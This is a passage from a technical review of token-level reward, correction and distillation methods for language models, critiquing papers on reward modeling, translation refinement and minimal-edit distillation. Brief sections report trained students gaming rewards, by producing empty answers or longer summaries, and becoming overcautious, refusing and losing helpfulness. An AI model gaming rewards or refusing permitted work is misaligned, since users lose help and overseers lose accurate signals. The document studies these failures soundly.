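FIGA, RLMEC and TLCR all ask a commercial model to keep its corrections short. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, use neither a commercial corrector nor an edit limit. Their reward model learns to correct answers from ordinary preference pairs, however much the two answers in a pair differ. A machine translation system published ten months later keeps the teacher but reduces each correction to one number for the whole answer. Neither method was tested on mathematics, so they are mainly evidence about how much the edit limit and token-level detail matter in other tasks.

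### Learning to correct from preference pairs

Each training example has a question $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The reward model is a language model that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_{\mathrm{RM}}(y^+ \mid x, y^-) \;-\; \log P_{\mathrm{RM}}(y^+ \mid x, y^+)$$

The first term trains the correction model to write the preferred answer when given the rejected one. The second trains it to copy the preferred answer unchanged, which gives it examples of text that needs no correction. Zhou and colleagues see using existing preference data as an advantage over RLMEC, which needs a teacher to write corrections.

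The resulting corrections can be drastic. In one published example, the input is a plan for sneaking into a closed restaurant to steal food, and the output is "That is not advisable." Replacing everything is reasonable here, because no small edit would make the plan harmless. But two summaries of the same dialogue may differ mostly in wording, and the loss treats those differences like any others. The safety data also contain 26,000 pairs for only 3,000 prompts, so a question can have several acceptable answers, and the wording that the reward model learns will be partly arbitrary.

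### The price of an unexpected word

To score a rollout, the reward model reads the question and the student's answer and generates its own version. Every token before the first difference gets +1. From that point on, the reward model predicts each next token from the student's text so far. The student's token gets 0 if it matches the prediction and −1 if it doesn't.

RLMEC also scores the student's text from left to right, but it uses each token's probability. Here only the top prediction counts, so a token ranked a close second gets the full −1.

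The paper's example shows the problem. Asked how to make bombs, the student begins "Making bombs is unsafe. If you need". The first four words match the reward model's and get +1 each. The reward model would have continued with "You", so "If" gets −1. "you" then matches and gets 0. The reward model's next word would have been "don't", so "need" gets −1. "If" is harmless but gets the same penalty as "need", the only word that turns the answer towards instructions.

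An early mismatch also prevents every later token from earning +1. Suppose the reward model predicts "hands" where the student wrote "gives" in the 17-token apple answer, but accepts the rest of the wording. Suppose it also accepts a final 8 after "15 - 6 = 8", since the two are consistent.

| Student's answer | Word expected after "and" | Tokens earning +1 | Tokens earning −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
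| Correct | gives | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Wrong, with 8 for 9 | gives | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Correct | hands | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A correct answer with one word that the reward model didn't predict scores 4, while a wrong answer in the predicted words scores 11. PPO also counts later rewards, so it attributes much of this loss to the unpredicted word, "gives". Without discounting, the return from "gives" onwards is −1, compared with +12 if the reward model had predicted it.

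How often this happens depends on how reliably the reward model copies harmless wording. The copying term in its loss should help, but only if the model identifies which answers are good enough to leave unchanged.

### Separating the reward model from the token rewards

Despite this weakness, the method clearly beat PPO with a scalar reward model. Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B students to answer safety questions and to summarize dialogues and Reddit posts. To separate the effect of a better reward model from the effect of finer rewards, they also ran PPO with the new model's token rewards summed into one reward for the whole answer.

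GPT-4 judged each student against the model it started from. These are the win rates on two of the tasks:

| Reward used in PPO | Dialogue summaries, 2B | Dialogue summaries, 7B | Safety, 2B | Safety, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Correction model, rewards summed | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Correction model, token rewards | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

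On summaries, changing the reward model added 19 and 24 points at the two sizes, and giving the rewards token by token added only 3 more at each. On safety, the new reward model added 12 and 4 points, and the token-level rewards added 17 at both sizes.

Head-to-head comparisons with scalar PPO show similar results. Across the three tasks and two model sizes, students with token rewards won 76.9% of the time on average, the paper's headline result, while students with summed rewards won 73.5%. On the four summary comparisons, token rewards led summed rewards by less than a point on average. On safety, they led by 13.6 points at 2B but only 4.0 at 7B, so the 17-point gain for the larger student looks less reliable.

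An experiment without reinforcement learning also suggests that the choice of reward model matters most on summaries. The student wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a reward model chose the best one for the student to copy. Choosing by summed token rewards beat choosing by the scalar model 67% to 80% of the time on the two summary tasks, but only 56% on safety.

Token rewards outperformed summed ones, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence of accurate credit assignment. That seems right for safety, at least for the smaller student, but the evidence on summaries is thin. Without discounting, an answer's total reward is the same either way, so both students have the same objective apart from the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Token rewards can therefore help only by making it easier for PPO to attribute the total to the right tokens.

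The wide ranges beside the paper's win rates, such as 0.83 ± 0.14, are not standard errors. Nearly all the ranges for trained students equal $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the win rate, which is the variance of a single win-or-lose verdict. Standard errors this wide would make most of these differences in win rate meaningless, but the uncertainty of the average is much smaller and shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

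On the 500 test dialogues, a win rate of 0.83 has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 3-point gain from token rewards on summaries could be due to chance at either size. The safety test set has 1,000 prompts, but the percentages in one safety ablation appear to come from about 100. Even with 100 prompts, a 17-point gain would be roughly three standard errors. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, which the paper does not report.

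### Length, refusals and empty answers

PPO with the scalar reward model made the students' summaries longer, increasing the average length from about 147 to 162 at 2B and 164 at 7B. GPT-4 had ranked the training summaries, and the preferred one was longer in 61% of pairs. With the correction model, the average length stayed within 2.5 of its starting value, whether or not the rewards were summed.

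Zhou and colleagues credit the richer feedback from a language-based model. A more specific explanation is that a scalar model can learn to favor longer summaries and keep rewarding extra length, whereas a model trained to write preferred summaries also learns roughly how long they are.

Length probably affected the win rates too. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-4, which judged the summaries, to choose the more concise of two that were similarly accurate (see their appendix). Some of scalar PPO's poor results on this task may therefore be due to length, in addition to any loss of accuracy.

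On safety questions, the corresponding failure was refusing to help. A separate reward model scored how helpful the answers were:

| Student | Helpfulness, 2B | Helpfulness, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | −3.45 | −2.65 |
| Scalar reward model | −9.57 | −12.23 |
| Correction model, rewards summed | −9.16 | −8.22 |
| Correction model, token rewards | −4.14 | −4.03 |

Here the token rewards accounted for most of the difference. A single low score for a partly unsafe answer lowers the probability of every token in it, so the student may stop giving detailed answers. Token penalties can leave the useful parts unpenalized.

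When asked how to give someone food poisoning, the scalar student called the statement offensive, and the summed-reward student replied in one sentence. The student with token rewards explained the causes and symptoms. But both students trained with the correction model falsely claimed that no one can deliberately give another person food poisoning. In the safety comparison, GPT-4 had to judge which answer was less harmful and more informative about safety, and its instructions did not mention accuracy.

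MT-Bench gives the same order at both sizes, but it has too few questions to separate scores this close. At 2B, scalar PPO scored 5.09, summed rewards 5.45 and token rewards 5.52, compared with 5.59 at the start.

The ablations confirm the danger of one-sided rewards that TLCR's experiments suggested. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the −1 rewards, the students learned to give empty answers, which contain no mismatches. They did this 68.5% of the time at 2B and 86% at 7B.

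Keeping only the +1s worked much better. Those students won 69% and 77% of comparisons with their starting models and lost 21% and 15%. But the full rule won 56% of comparisons with the positive-only version and lost about 25% at both sizes, with the rest tied. This is better evidence for explicit penalties than FIGA's ablation, in which penalties helped only on TruthfulQA. However, the positive-only rule also discourages mismatches, because the first mismatch ends the run of rewards.

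GPT-4 also preferred the answers of students trained with token rewards to the correction model's own rewrites of the starting model's answers, 73% to 82% of the time depending on the task and model size. Simple imitation of those rewrites is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain. On safety, however, a rewrite as brief as "That is not advisable" would lose easily to a more informative answer.

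Token rewards also helped on unfamiliar prompts. When the reward models were trained on Reddit posts and the students on prompts from XSum, a collection of news articles, token rewards beat scalar PPO 72% of the time at 2B and 68% at 7B.

These results show that a correction signal can be useful without an edit limit, but a limit might still help. A direct test would train the same reward model on minimal edits of the same rejected answers, and no run did this. The limit may also matter less for safety, where the whole answer is often the problem, than for a long calculation with one wrong number.

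### Rewarding closeness to a teacher's refinement

Lee, Ye and He (2025), in *RL from Teacher-Model Refinement*, keep a strong teacher and have it correct fresh rollouts throughout training. The student drafts several translations of a sentence, GPT-4o refines each draft, and the student earns more the closer a draft was to its own refinement. The reward combines two measures of closeness:

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\mathrm{COMET}} + \alpha\, R_{\mathrm{edit}}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{edit}} = s\!\left(1 - \frac{D(\hat y, y^*)}{\max(|\hat y|, |y^*|)}\right)$$

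$D$ is the Levenshtein distance between the draft $\hat y$ and the refinement $y^*$. COMET is a trained metric that estimates how well a translation preserves meaning, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The function $s$ returns −1 if the similarity is below the average for recent drafts, and otherwise rises linearly from 0 at the average to 1 at the 90th percentile. Lee and colleagues tested edit distance alone ($\alpha = 1$), COMET alone ($\alpha = 0$) and an equal mix.

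Every token in a draft shares this reward, apart from a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, so the method discards the location of the edits. The reward still depends on how much the teacher edits. If the apple answer were a draft, correcting only the two numbers would give a similarity of 0.88, and the reworded correction would give 0.47. With an average of 0.7 and a 90th percentile of 0.9, the same draft would get an $R_{\mathrm{edit}}$ of +0.91 in the first case and −1 in the second. The average offers some protection, because it falls if the teacher rewrites everything heavily. But +0.91 is also a high reward for a wrong answer, because edit distance counts changed words regardless of how serious the mistake is.

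Lee and colleagues describe the refinements as minimal, but the prompt they print sets no limit on edits. It asks GPT-4o to improve the translation, adapt names to the target language, match the tone, fix the grammar and make the result "natural, idiomatic, and fluid". In their example, a Korean news item about the series Squid Game, the refinement corrects the mangled title "Ongiye Game" but also changes "hides his identity" to "conceals his identity". Some rewording is legitimate because fluency is part of a good translation, but the change from "hides" to "conceals" is hard to justify.

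Refining the student's draft can also preserve its mistakes. The Korean text dates the event to the 9th without naming a month. The draft says September 9, and the refinement keeps the invented month. GPT-4o's independent translation gives only the 9th.

For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the table gives average COMET scores over ten translation directions and the accuracy of names translated from English into five languages. (One of the paper's tables prints a starting COMET score of 88.23, but the ten scores average 88.27.)

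| Training | COMET | Accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88.27 | 26.56 |
| DPO | 88.63 | 27.19 |
| Reinforcement learning with fixed GPT-4o translations | 88.80 | 28.20 |
| Refinements, edit distance only | 88.76 | 29.62 |
| Refinements, COMET only | 88.93 | 29.35 |
| Refinements, equal mix | 88.84 | 29.71 |

The comparison with fixed translations matters most here because it tests whether a correction of the student's own text is a better target than an independent answer. Lee and colleagues use the COMET-only version for this comparison, so edit distance did not contribute to their reported lead of 0.13 points on COMET and 1.15 on names. With edit distance alone, the student was slightly behind the fixed translations on COMET but still ahead on names.

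COMET was also the training reward in the leading version, so the small gain on it is less impressive. Accuracy on names is a more independent measure, but the first guideline in the teacher's prompt is to adapt names, which may explain part of the lead in name accuracy. Two smaller students also improved on both measures, but they had no comparison against fixed translations. FIGA's student also learned more from revisions of its answers than from references, by a much wider margin.

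## Minimal-edit distillation: scoring a wrong answer without rewriting it

Minimal-edit distillation, which Ye and colleagues at Meta Superintelligence Labs published in October 2026, brings back the instruction to edit minimally. The teacher's prompt contains this instruction and the student's wrong answer, but the teacher never generates a correction. Training uses only the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the tokens the student has already written. RLMEC scored answers in a similar way, but its reward model first had to learn minimal rewriting from Claude 2's examples.

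On geometry problems with diagrams, a 2-billion-parameter student reached 55.4% with this method and 44.7% with GRPO. But the GRPO student had much less information to learn from, and no experiment isolates the effect of the edit instruction.

### On-policy distillation

Ordinary distillation trains the student to copy texts that a teacher wrote. When the student later writes its own answers, it makes mistakes that never occur in those texts, and it has had no practice continuing after such mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes this mismatch as the problem that on-policy distillation addresses. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them token by token.

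The reward for a token, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines it, is the difference between two log-probabilities:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The reward is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if lower. The reward averaged over the student's own answers equals the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probability distribution is from the teacher's. Raising the reward therefore moves the student towards the teacher.

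In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines reproduced the Qwen team's finding that on-policy distillation matches reinforcement learning on reasoning tests with a fraction of the compute.

The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. In one experiment in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), the two had the same size and architecture, but only the teacher had trained on GSM8K. The teacher solved 20.5% of the test problems and the student 14.4%. After distillation, the student did better than its teacher.

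In some recent systems, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, add a correct solution or an error message to the teacher's prompt. On a set of programming problems, their 8-billion-parameter student reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

### The student's answer as its own rewrite

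Ye and colleagues train vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems. Small models often misread the diagrams. Giving the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model an accurate written description of each diagram raised its accuracy from 32% to 46%, close to the 49% that the 8-billion-parameter model reached without descriptions. They aim to train the small model to do as well without the descriptions.

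Only the teacher receives the description, which Meta's Muse Spark model wrote in advance. The teacher also receives a reference solution and the student's wrong answer. For the reference solutions, Ye and colleagues sampled 32 attempts per problem from a teacher given the description and kept the first with the right final answer. They dropped problems on which all 32 failed, which reduced the 2B student's training set from about 2,100 problems to 1,800.

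The teacher is prompted to produce a correct solution "by making the SMALLEST possible change", copying everything else verbatim, keeping the student's style and adding no comments. As in RLMEC, the student's original answer is then used in place of a rewrite, and the teacher scores each of its tokens. The teacher therefore processes the answer twice, first as the text to correct and then as the supposed correction.

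The score for each token is the reward from ordinary on-policy distillation with its sign reversed:

$$k_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x_{\mathrm{edit}}, y_{<t})$$

The teacher's input $x_{\mathrm{edit}}$ includes the question, the description, the reference solution, the wrong answer and the instruction. A positive $k_t$ means that the teacher assigns the token a lower probability than the student does, and only tokens with a positive $k_t$ enter the loss.

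Suppose the student again writes that Tom has 15 − 6 = 8 apples left. An ordinary teacher, with only the question in its prompt, and a minimal-edit teacher might score four tokens in this answer as follows.

| Token | Student's probability | Ordinary teacher's | $k_t$ | Minimal-edit teacher's | $k_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.06 | 0.99 | −0.10 |
| gives | 0.40 | 0.15 | +0.98 | 0.97 | −0.89 |
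| 8, after "15 - 6 =" | 0.60 | 0.01 | +4.09 | 0.02 | +3.40 |
| 8, in the last sentence | 0.98 | 0.97 | +0.01 | 0.90 | +0.09 |

The ordinary teacher assigns a lower probability to "gives" only because other wordings would work as well. The minimal-edit teacher's prompt includes the student's wording and an instruction to repeat it, so $k_t$ is negative for harmless words and they don't contribute to the loss.

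The last row shows why the rule's lack of a margin is a weakness. The minimal-edit teacher assigns the final 8 a probability of 90%, but the token still enters the loss because the student assigns it an even higher probability.

The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} k_t$$

where $M$ is the set of selected tokens and $\lambda$ is 0.01. If the two 8s are the only selected tokens, their average $k_t$ is 1.74, which adds about 0.017 to the loss.

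The teacher's probability is constant during the update, so the gradient of the loss as printed penalises every selected token with the same weight, as FIGA did with its edited tokens. Only the sign of $k_t$ matters. Ordinary on-policy distillation weights each token by its score, which would make the penalty on the first 8 about 40 times as large as on the second.

With either weighting, the penalty on a token stops once the student's probability for it falls below the teacher's, because $k_t$ becomes negative. FIGA needed a separate filter to avoid penalising tokens that were already unlikely.

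### Why only wrong answers go to the teacher

A verifier checks the final answer of each rollout. Rollouts with wrong answers go to the teacher, and the rest go to GRPO. GRPO still computes advantages from all eight rollouts for the problem, so a right answer is reinforced more when it is rare. Wrong answers no longer receive GRPO's uniform penalty.

This routing also provides a signal on problems where GRPO provides none. If all eight rollouts are wrong, their rewards are equal, their advantages are zero, and the student learns nothing from GRPO. The teacher can still mark tokens in all eight. Such cases are common for a weak student. Before training, the 2B model failed all eight attempts on 46% of the test problems.

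Research on other forms of distillation supports the division. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*, found that distilling only wrong answers kept most of the benefit of distillation, while distilling only right ones made the student worse. They argue that matching one right answer to another imposes arbitrary preferences between equally good solutions. In *H²SD* (2026), swapping the treatment of right and wrong answers left a 30-billion-parameter model worse than before training. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, a study from Apple, finds that teachers' signals are much closer to an estimate of the ideal update on wrong answers than on right ones.

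### The tokens it selects

The main worked example is a problem about a right triangle with a 60° angle and a hypotenuse of 32. The student mistakes 32 for the length of one of the shorter sides and answers 32√3, but the correct answer is 16. A teacher given the description but no edit prompt assigns a positive $k_t$ to 224 of the answer's 515 tokens, including many in correct passages. The minimal-edit teacher selects a position in the phrase that names the wrong hypotenuse.

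This contrast can't be credited to the instruction alone, because the first teacher also lacks the reference solution and the copy of the student's answer. The minimal-edit teacher misses some errors too. The student repeats its misreading later in the solution, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't select some of the repetitions.

In another example, the student mistakes a diameter of 10 cm for a radius and calculates an arc length of 22.69 cm, twice the correct value. The minimal-edit teacher gives the heaviest penalty to the words that identify 10 cm as the radius, and little or no penalty to most of the later calculation. A good scorer should treat the apple answer the same way, penalising the false subtraction much more than the final 8 that follows from it.

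Comparing the answer with a written rewrite would penalise more of it than the scores do. For a third problem, the student sets up the right calculation, 56 × cos 42°, but gets 41.2 when the product rounds to 41.6. Ye and colleagues show a possible minimal rewrite of this answer, although training never uses it. The rewrite corrects the number but also deletes an unnecessary passage about the sine function. A comparison of the two texts would therefore penalise that harmless passage as well as the error, whereas the scores concentrate near the faulty multiplication.

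Over the whole training run, the rule kept about 2% of the tokens in wrong answers. The 2B student's responses averaged 783 tokens, so that is about 16 tokens per answer. Ye and colleagues do not report how many of the kept tokens mark real mistakes. They give three encouraging examples, but they selected these themselves.

### Accuracy after training

The 2B student had an 8B teacher, and the 8B student had a 32B teacher. In the same-size runs, the teacher was a frozen copy of the student. No student received a description at test time. The Geometry3K figures are pass@1, the percentage of sampled answers that are correct. MathVerse is a separate benchmark of math problems with diagrams.

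| Training | Geometry3K, 2B | MathVerse, 2B | Geometry3K, 8B | MathVerse, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 32.1 | 37.8 | 49.1 | 51.1 |
| Copying solutions that describe the diagram first | 47.5 | 37.9 | 69.1 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 44.7 | 42.1 | 66.4 | 55.1 |
| Full-token distillation | 40.4 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 57.8 |
| Full-token distillation with the description | 48.7 | 40.0 | 70.8 | 58.2 |
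| Minimal-edit distillation, larger teacher | 55.4 | 45.8 | 69.9 | 59.0 |
| Minimal-edit distillation, same-size teacher | 49.8 | 46.9 | 69.3 | 53.0 |

Geometry3K has about 600 test problems, so each score has a standard error of at most two points from the choice of problems. With the 2B student, minimal-edit distillation leads GRPO by 10.7 points and full-token distillation with the description by 6.7, both well beyond that error. With the 8B student, it leads GRPO by 3.5 points but trails full-token distillation by 0.9. The two forms of distillation are also within a point of each other on MathVerse at 8B, so minimal-edit distillation clearly beats full-token distillation only with the smaller student.

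Results on the perception tests were also mixed. On Geoperception, which tests basic relations such as whether a point lies on a line, the 2B student scored 45.5% after minimal-edit distillation, 32.0% after full-token distillation with the description and 27.9% after GRPO. But the students learned to describe diagrams better from full-token distillation. The 8B student's descriptions covered 87.8% of the facts in the reference descriptions after full-token distillation, compared with 72.7% after minimal-edit distillation. This is probably because full-token distillation trains on every change the description makes to the teacher's probabilities, while the minimal-edit loss uses only a few tokens in failed solutions.

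At 8B, the gap between the same-size and larger teachers is negligible on Geometry3K, but on MathVerse the same-size teacher's student is six points behind and does worse than the GRPO student. Ye and colleagues describe the 8B gap as negligible, which fits only the Geometry3K result. At 2B, the same-size teacher gives the best MathVerse score in the table. The same-size teacher still relies on a stronger model, Muse Spark, which wrote the descriptions.

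Ye and colleagues also trained an older 7B model, Qwen2.5-VL, and compared the result with five published models that other groups had built from it. Their version scored 54.3% on Geometry3K and 49.3% on MathVerse, while the best of the other five on each test scored 52.2% and 48.9%. The other groups used different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method itself.

### What GRPO had to learn from

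GRPO's only feedback was whether the final answer was right, while minimal-edit distillation also used a description of each diagram, a worked solution and, in the main runs, a teacher four times the student's size.

The worked reference solutions account for much of the lead. Without them, the 2B student scored 47.1% on Geometry3K and 43.8% on MathVerse, only 2.4 and 1.7 points above GRPO. This ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the description, which remained in the teacher's prompt. Removing the description only from the prompt wouldn't isolate its effect either, because the reference solutions came from a teacher that had used it.

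Ye and colleagues tried giving GRPO the descriptions by putting them in the student's prompt during training. At test time, without descriptions, the 2B student solved only 17.3% of the problems, far fewer than before training. It had presumably learned to rely on the text and neglect the image. Training on a mix of prompts with and without descriptions raised this to 43.0%, slightly below ordinary GRPO.

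Another way to use the extra information is to train students to copy solutions that begin with a description of the diagram. At 8B, these students did nearly as well on Geometry3K as those trained with minimal edits. On MathVerse, however, copying lowered the 8B student's score by 7.6 points, while minimal-edit distillation raised it by 7.9, so imitating solutions doesn't explain the gain on unfamiliar problems.

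The weight $\lambda$ on the corrective term raises a more serious doubt. These are the results for the 2B student with the 8B teacher:

| Training | Geometry3K pass@1 | Geometry3K pass@8 | MathVerse | Geoperception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.7 | 62.5 | 42.1 | 27.9 |
| $\lambda$ = 0.001 | 44.2 | 73.6 | 42.5 | 37.3 |
| $\lambda$ = 0.005 | 43.2 | 72.1 | 39.0 | 37.4 |
| $\lambda$ = 0.01 | 55.4 | 79.4 | 45.8 | 45.5 |
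| $\lambda$ = 0.05 | 40.7 | 69.7 | 42.3 | 39.6 |
| $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 36.6 | 65.5 | 41.1 | 35.7 |

Only one of the five weights, 0.01, beats GRPO on pass@1. Halving it lowers the score by 12 points, to slightly below the score at a tenth of the weight. Either the method is extremely sensitive to this setting, or results vary a great deal between training runs. The paper reports no repeated runs, which would distinguish the two. The same weight also beats GRPO on Geometry3K at 8B, so the 2B result is unlikely to be pure luck, but the 10.7-point lead may well overstate the method's advantage.

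The gain in pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, is more robust. Every weight beats GRPO both on this measure and on Geoperception. One would expect this if the teacher helps most on problems where all eight rollouts fail and GRPO has nothing to learn from.

### The danger of rewarding copying

When Ye and colleagues removed the mask and trained on every token in a wrong answer, the student's entropy exploded. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and a model with very high entropy writes almost at random. Training on a random 2% of the tokens had the same result, so using fewer tokens is not enough to keep the student stable, and the choice of tokens matters.

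The cause is the copying that protects the student's wording. A teacher that has the answer in its prompt gives most of the tokens a probability close to 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so $k_t$ is roughly $\log \pi_\theta(y_t)$, and its average over tokens drawn from the student is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t)\big] = -H(\pi_\theta)$$

where $H$ is the entropy. Minimising the loss then amounts to maximising entropy. In terms of rewards, a copying teacher gives about 2.3 to a token that the student sampled at 10% and only 0.1 to one sampled at 90%, whatever their merits. The student learns to prefer its own unlikely choices.

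A random mask has the same problem because most of the tokens it keeps are copied. The corrective mask removes every token to which the teacher assigns at least as much probability as the student does, including nearly all the copied ones.

The mask therefore fixes a problem that the edit prompt helps to create. Li and colleagues distil all the tokens in wrong answers, and their training remains stable. Their teacher's prompt contains a different, successful rollout, so the teacher has no copy of the wrong answer to repeat.

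Hübotter and colleagues tested adding the student's own attempt to the teacher's prompt on programming tasks. Before training, this raised the share of cases in which the teacher's program produced the same output as the student's first attempt from 10% to 30%. It lowered the trained student's accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5% and its entropy from 0.38 to 0.23. Ye and colleagues found the opposite effect on entropy, probably because they use a different loss. Hübotter and colleagues train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, and a teacher that copies the attempt concentrates its probability on the token the student wrote. Ye and colleagues use only the probability of the sampled token.

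The minimal-edit distillation run without a reward for right answers failed in the opposite way. Its entropy collapsed, and its responses grew to the length limit. Accuracy fell markedly in both kinds of failure.

### The missing test of the instruction

The ablations start from full-token distillation with the description, then add the minimal-edit teacher, the reward for right answers and a mask, in that order. Ye and colleagues never apply the corrective mask to a teacher without the edit prompt, so the effect of that prompt remains unknown.

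The 6.7-point lead over full-token distillation at 2B doesn't measure that effect either, because the minimal-edit student also benefited from reference solutions and from GRPO on its right answers, and the full-token student had neither. Li and colleagues used routing without an edit prompt, and their 8B student averaged 77.4% on five tests of science and tool use, compared with 71.1% for distillation alone and 74.0% for GRPO. Their method also gives less weight to tokens on which the teacher is uncertain, so routing may not account for the whole gain.

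Masking is possible without an edit prompt. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (2026) distils the 10% of tokens to which the teacher assigns the lowest probability, along with their immediate neighbours. *Reflective On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) locates the first wrong sentence and distils everything from that sentence onward.

A fair test would give two teachers the same description, reference solution and copy of the student's answer, but instruct only one to edit minimally. The teacher without the instruction might select far more tokens, so each run should keep the same number, such as the 2% with the highest $k_t$. A third run without the copy of the answer would show whether including it matters more than the instruction.

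Evidence from a different system suggests that a reference solution alone is not enough to locate mistakes. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) marked the incorrect sentences in students' solutions to logic puzzles and math problems, then measured how much the teacher's probabilities shifted just after the first error, compared with correct passages in the same solution. With the reference solution in the teacher's prompt, the shift was between −0.17 and +0.21 standard deviations across three students and three sets of problems. With a written critique from GPT-5.2, it was between 0.63 and 1.20.

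Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding a mistake takes reasoning, and that a model doesn't do this reasoning when it only scores text. The minimal-edit teacher also writes nothing before it scores. However, its prompt contains the whole wrong answer and a request to correct it, which might make it easier to compare the answer with the reference solution. The solutions in the geometry experiments are also much shorter than most of those Maniparambil and colleagues studied. They did not test a minimal-edit prompt, so we don't know whether a teacher given one would pass their test.

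It is also unclear how much training benefits from locating errors precisely. In a short experiment on logic puzzles, Maniparambil and colleagues combined GRPO with a teacher given only the reference solution, and accuracy on puzzles larger than those in training rose from 50.9% to 56.7%. A teacher given critiques raised it by 5.5 points. The first teacher was about as useful even though its scores barely change at errors. Using both teachers gave 60.6%, so the two signals seem to help in different ways.

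### Compute cost

Minimal-edit distillation needs longer teacher prompts than ordinary on-policy distillation, but it scores only the wrong answers. Ye and colleagues estimate that the two methods use the same amount of compute when about a third of the rollouts are wrong. The 8B student was wrong 27.5% of the time during training, so each step used 7% less compute than ordinary distillation. The 2B student was wrong 45.6% of the time, and its steps used 13% more. The compute needed falls as the student improves, because fewer answers go to the teacher.

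GRPO needs no teacher. By the same formulas, the minimal-edit teacher adds about 57% to the compute needed to train the 8B student and 91% for the 2B student. With the same compute, GRPO could therefore run for roughly one and a half to two times as many steps. These figures exclude the preparation, in which Muse Spark described every diagram and a teacher attempted every training problem 32 times.

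## Does asking for minimal edits keep stylistic changes out?

Asking for minimal edits keeps out only some stylistic changes, judging by code repair and grammar correction, where researchers can count needless changes. In both fields, the instruction reduces the number of edits and raises the share that are necessary, but many needless edits remain. For mathematics, the nearest evidence is a single geometry answer in which a teacher with neither the edit prompt nor the reference solution marked 224 of 515 tokens.

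Edit distance can show whether the instruction reduces the number of edits, but not whether the remaining edits are corrective, because it counts stylistic edits too. Suppose a teacher makes ten edits to an answer, eight of them stylistic, and the instruction halves both kinds. The distance falls from 10 to 5, but four fifths of the edits are still stylistic.

### Edit distance in FIGA, RLMEC and CLAIR

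Guo and colleagues counted an average of 39.38 edit operations between Alpaca's answers and ChatGPT's revisions, and 75.69 between Alpaca's answers and the reference answers. Almost any revision would be closer to Alpaca's answers than the reference answers are, because the reference answers were not written as revisions. A fair baseline would be revisions that ChatGPT wrote without being asked for a low edit distance, but FIGA's experiments don't include any.

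The revisions raised the average reward score by 2.85 points, or 0.072 per edit, while the references, which replace the response wholesale, raised it by 5.01 points, or 0.066 per edit. If the instruction had removed most of the stylistic edits, we would expect each remaining edit to raise the score by much more than an edit in the references. The similar gains per edit suggest that it did not, though only tentatively, because the reward model's scale may not be linear. That conclusion is consistent with FIGA, where penalising every changed token harmed the student.

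Chen and colleagues found that corrections by Claude 2 and by the trained rewriter were both much closer to the student's wrong answer than the reference solution was. This comparison has the same weak baseline as FIGA's and covers only question answering. The rewriter made slightly smaller changes than Claude 2 while correcting about as many answers, which suggests that some of Claude 2's edits were unnecessary.

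The most informative distances come from CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), a method for making preference pairs. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4-turbo to minimally revise answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and treats each revision as the better answer in its pair. It also builds pairs in other ways from the same 32,000 prompts. In the table, token overlap is the share of a pair's tokens that appear in both texts.

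| The student's answer compared with | Edit distance in characters | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | 1,108 | 43% |
| Another answer by the student | 1,258 | 39% |
| A fresh answer by GPT-4-turbo | 1,607 | 24% |

The teacher's revision is 31% closer to the student's first attempt than a fresh answer from the teacher is. A fresh answer is a better baseline than a reference answer because the same model wrote it, although it differs from the revision in more than the instruction. But the revision is only 12% closer than the student's own second attempt, even though the student wasn't asked to stay close to the first. The revision isn't minimal in any ordinary sense, because it changes about as much as starting again would.

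An example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues shows GPT-4-turbo making stylistic changes along with a correction. A user lists five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to the list. The student's answer says in one place that two of the five are in Paris and in another that three are. Changing the 2 to a 3 would fix the contradiction. GPT-4-turbo does this, but it also converts three out of five to 60%, adds that this "underscores the city's significance in the list", and praises Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". At the end, it calls the example "notably pertinent" and drops the student's closing question to the user.

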